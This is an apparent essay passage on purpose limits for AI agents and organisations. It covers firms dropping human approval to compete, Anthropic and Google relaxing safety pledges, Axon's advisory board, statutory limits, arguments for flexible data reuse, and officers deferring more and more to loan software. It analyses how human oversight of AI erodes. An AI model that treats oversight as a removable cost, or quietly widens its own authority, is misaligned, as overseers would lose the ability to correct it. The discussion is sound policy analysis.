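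Suppose two haulage firms use agents to plan deliveries. At one, a dispatcher must approve every job, so an offer that arrives at 3 a.m. waits until morning. The other lets its agent accept jobs and set prices overnight, and wins the work. The first firm's agent has never broken its purpose limit, but every lost job gives the owner a reason to remove that limit.

This reasoning assumes that oversight costs a firm more than the mistakes it prevents. But an agent that accepts a load at half the proper price also loses the firm money, and insurers or large customers may insist on human checks. Kulveit and colleagues describe incentives but don't measure which cost is larger, and the answer probably differs between trades. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticizes the mechanisms behind their scenario and a similar one. The argument is most convincing where mistakes hurt someone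 other than the firm. A shop that stops checking refunds saves the wages immediately, while most of the errors hurt its customers.

### The missing third party

Data-protection law lets people outside an organization enforce its purpose limits. A patient has rights against the clinic that holds her records, and a regulator can investigate and fine the clinic. Neither has a stake in the clinic's plans, so the clinic can't remove the limit just by changing its mind.

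A limit on an agent's authority mainly protects the principal from the agent, and a principal who no longer wants that protection can widen the grant or ratify what the agent has already done. Often no outsider can object, though this depends on who the principal is.

If Emily decides that her agent may delete old emails after all, nobody else has standing to stop her, and in most cases nobody should, because it is her mailbox. Her friends might dislike having software read their messages, but the GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities.

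The furniture shop's shareholders, employees and customers all have some rights against it. A customer can object to the misuse of personal data or sue for a refund. In Germany, an employer whose staff have elected a works council needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees. A council could therefore have refused to let the office use its electronic badges to check attendance. But a customer of the furniture shop has no right to object merely because an agent approved for refunds now closes accounts.

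Mireille Hildebrandt's *Slaves to Big Data. Or Are We?* treats purpose binding as a core principle of constitutional government, rooted in the principle of legality, under which officials have only the powers the law gives them. A claimant who loses housing benefit can appeal, and members of parliament can question the minister. Claimants need these protections more than shoppers do, because they can't take their claims to another benefits office. But an appeal usually concerns one person's claim, so it may never reveal that software has started ranking everyone's claims.

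Handing work to software can also remove people inside the organization who might have objected. As Dykstra points out, an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the organization has arranged for someone to be. An officer told to process troublesome claimants last might refuse or tell a journalist. An AI agent might refuse too, but claimants have less reason to count on it.

### Promises to oneself

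A principal can announce a limit publicly, so that lifting it would at least embarrass them. Google promised in 2018 not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. Fortune's *Google's AI views evolve in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape* (2025) reports that the company removed those promises in February 2025, while two of its executives described a "global competition" for leadership in AI.

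Anthropic's commitment was more precise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with a more flexible one. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member contrasting the new approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by July.

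The company's explanation closely matches what Kulveit and colleagues predicted a year earlier. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who saw no sense in "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That argument may still be right even though a company has an obvious interest in blaming its competitors.

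The board member's image comes from the story of Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. It worked because he had ordered the sailors to ignore any later request to untie him. A company's staff normally have to follow the current board, so they can't ignore its later orders as the sailors did.

A limit in a contract has a second party who can insist on it. In the same week that Anthropic released the new policy, it refused to drop the two limits in its contract with the US Department of Defense, and the department had to find other suppliers. The stakes differed in the two cases, so they don't prove that contracts hold better than promises, but the department couldn't remove the limits without Anthropic's agreement.

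A company may lose contracts or months of progress by keeping a promise to itself, and face only some criticism for breaking it. Such promises are still useful, because a published text lets outsiders see exactly what changed. They can also lead to rules that the company cannot lift. GovAI notes that safety policies like Anthropic's have been a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the EU.

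A private user could use a delay instead. Emily's software might narrow her agent's permissions immediately but wait a day before widening them. She would have to wait even when she had a good reason to give the agent more authority. The delay would protect her from a moment's impatience but not from a settled wish to hand over more, and she could probably turn it off.

### Giving someone else the power to refuse

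Axon, which makes police body cameras, asked an outside ethics board about adding face recognition to them. Biometric Update's *Axon pledges not to add facial biometrics to body cameras* reports that the board found in 2019 that the technology was not ready, and that the company agreed not to sell it for that use. Nine members later resigned over a plan to put Tasers on drones.

In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that look for about 7,000 people on a watch list. In an Associated Press report carried by the Daily Herald, a former chair of the board worried that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert scrutiny. According to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*, the police had not obtained approval from Alberta's privacy commissioner. The article quotes a critic named Christian, who wrote that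 cameras meant to watch the police for the public were now "being retrofitted to watch the public on the police's behalf."

Axon's board could only make recommendations, so the company was free to follow its advice in 2019 and change course later. A separate body protects a purpose limit better if its refusal is binding and the principal does not control its members or what they see. The benefits office already needs its welfare-rights adviser's signature to change the assistant's grant. It could strengthen this safeguard by letting a claimants' organization choose the adviser, and by requiring the adviser's consent to any change in the signature rule itself. Otherwise the head of the office could appoint someone more agreeable or drop the requirement. These protections slow decisions, and some refusals will turn out to be mistaken. The government department above the office could still abolish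 the arrangement.

The office could also give claimants a right to know when software takes on a new role in their cases, and to object. Claimants have more reason than the office to notice if ranking delays their claims. The office would have to explain changes and deal with objections, many of which might be groundless. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier doubt that individual rights work well against AI systems, because breaches are hard to prove, often do little damage in any single case and seldom reach a court. An organization that could complain on behalf of all claimants would avoid some of these problems.

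Legislators can weaken such rights too. *Digitaler Omnibus*, from the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that Uber drivers have used requests for their own data to defend their rights at work. It also describes a study in which the European Trade Union Institute expects the Digital Omnibus to weaken employees' data-protection rights.

A statutory limit can also bind a company's competitors, which removes much of the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow AI development without help from regulators. But a national law does not bind firms abroad, so it addresses only part of Google's argument about global competition.

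Statutes are also slow to change, even when change would help. A parliamentary majority can still remove the limit, as happened with Eurodac but not with Germany's toll law. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people to use their growing wealth to influence politics. If they do, a statute will be harder to keep because of the same pressure that makes it necessary.

The Digital Omnibus shows how this kind of limit comes under public pressure. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) quotes the Irish minister Helen McEntee as saying that the Council's position would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy". The privacy group noyb thinks it would do the reverse. noyb could read the text and campaign against it before it became law, but a customer of the furniture shop gets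 no such warning when the shop rewrites its agent's grant.

### The case for flexible reuse

Strict limits also prevent useful work. Suppose the benefits office's assistant has permission to read whole case files. While preparing a letter, it notices that the claimant qualifies for a disability payment that nobody has mentioned to her. The assistant's purpose is to tell claimants what officers have decided, so under a strict limit it should not tell her about the payment.

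Biega and Finck's *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* collects several arguments against purpose limitation. One, from Mayer-Schönberger and Padova's *Regime Change?* (2016), is that big data can reach its potential only if organizations reuse data repeatedly for different purposes. For instance, recordings from voice-operated devices could help train software that predicts illness.

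Zarsky (2017), in *Incompatible*, argues that the GDPR's rules on purpose, data minimization (collecting no more than necessary), automated decisions and sensitive data do not fit large-scale data analysis. Zarsky expected that many of the rules would soon become irrelevant, or else would make analysis less efficient and hold back innovation in Europe without necessarily giving people more privacy. Researchers later found vague cookie and app policies, which give the first prediction some support. Weak enforcement could also explain them, however, and that is as much a reason to enforce the purpose rule better as to drop it.

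*Privacy for the Homo Digitalis* (Moerel and Prins, 2016) proposes replacing the purpose test with a single test of legitimate interest, covering data from collection to destruction. An organization would have to weigh the interest it serves against the interests of the people concerned. Moerel's *Purpose or Interest* gives the example of a phone app that tracks people's movements and calls to predict who will catch flu. Many people would feel differently about a commercial version than about one the World Health Organization ran during a pandemic, though both have the same purpose.

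In *On the Death of Purpose Limitation*, Moerel and Prins also argue that purposes no longer limit anything. An airline needs a passenger's name and date of birth to sell a ticket, and the sale provides an objective measure of what data is necessary. But they point out that a company that combines data to create a new service chooses the purpose itself, and that purpose then justifies whatever data the service needs. A principal who limits its own AI agent is equally free to choose the purpose.

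Moerel and Prins want limits on what companies can collect. They expect their test to allow less data processing in some cases, because companies now use consent and contracts to avoid weighing anyone else's interests.

Under an interest test, the assistant could probably tell the claimant about the disability payment, since that would help her and harm nobody. It might also be able to report her to the fraud department over an inconsistency in her file, since taxpayers have an interest in stopping false claims. The result would depend on who weighed the interests, and the office would normally do so first. Legislators could also decide the balance in advance, as noyb thinks the Council's October text would do for AI. Moerel and Prins propose a real weighing of interests, so deciding the balance in advance is not their test, but it shows how easily someone could reduce their test to a formality.

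Defenders of purpose limitation reply that its drawbacks are smaller than critics claim. Biega and Finck cite research in which adding information about users improved personalized search less and less, and simulations in which search and recommendations still worked well after researchers shuffled data between users' profiles. This is good evidence that companies could often manage with less data, but weaker evidence that they could manage with limits on how they use it, because a small dataset can still be valuable for something nobody planned. Biega and Finck also accept that using less data can make a system worse for some groups, and that checking for unfairness may require sensitive information.

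They also concede to the critics that skilful drafting can satisfy the duty to specify a purpose. A streaming company could replace "improving user experience" with "providing personalized video recommendations" and carry on as before. But they find that the ban on incompatible uses is a much stronger constraint once a company has stated its purpose. A shop that collected an address for billing could not then use it to recommend products by location.

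Dependable limits may also bring economic benefits. In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, Berjon argues that people and businesses invest and trade where they can rely on the rules and their enforcement. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier similarly expect trust to encourage data sharing.

A purpose limit also allows good new uses, because somebody can ask to change it. The welfare-rights adviser could approve messages about unclaimed benefits in an afternoon and refuse automatic fraud reports. Asking takes time, and a claimant might lose a month's payment while waiting. But prior approval is easier to justify for an AI agent than for much data analysis. An agent with a new task may act on a claimant's case the same day, whereas a statistician reusing old benefit records for a new purpose usually changes nothing in the claimant's life.

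### Deference to a system that keeps to its task

People's expectations can also change while a purpose stays the same. Biega and Finck worry that a test based on what people expect may weaken over time, because people come to accept practices they would once have rejected. The human check on an AI system can weaken in a similar way.

Suppose a bank approves software to advise its loan officers. In the first year the officers reject one recommendation in ten, and by the fourth they reject one in 500. The software's purpose, data and model haven't changed, and under the rules officers still decide. Strictly, its authority hasn't grown, because the bank permits it only to advise. But it now effectively decides who gets a loan, and this change wouldn't violate any purpose rule.

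The officers may have learned that the advice is good. The bank could test this by planting applications with known errors, or by having officers decide some cases before they see the recommendation. The studies in which programmers grew more lenient give some reason for concern, though loan officers might be more careful.

Baum and colleagues explain that people struggle to monitor an automated system well for long, because their attention drifts and they get used to anomalies. The tone of the system's output can make this harder. Dykstra observes that human colleagues say when they don't know something, while current AI systems write in nearly the same fluent tone whether or not they have good grounds. A loan officer therefore gets little warning about which recommendations to examine closely.

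Even checking each recommendation might not be enough. Baum and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that responds correctly to every pedestrian and junction but ignores its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Each loan refusal might look reasonable while the bank gradually stopped lending to new businesses, just as the research leader's agent had a good reason for each meeting it declined.

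Eventually, people may no longer have the skill to challenge the software. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to invest less in skills that they think AI will soon replace. If the bank stopped training loan officers and the experienced ones retired, its staff would still have the right to reject a recommendation but might no longer know when to do so. A whole economy could hand its decisions to software this way while every AI system kept to its stated purpose.

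The bank could write protections against this into the grant. It might require officers to decide one application in twenty without the software, and order a review if they almost never rejected its advice. The bank would then be paying people to do work the software could do, and a competitor without such a rule could offer cheaper loans.
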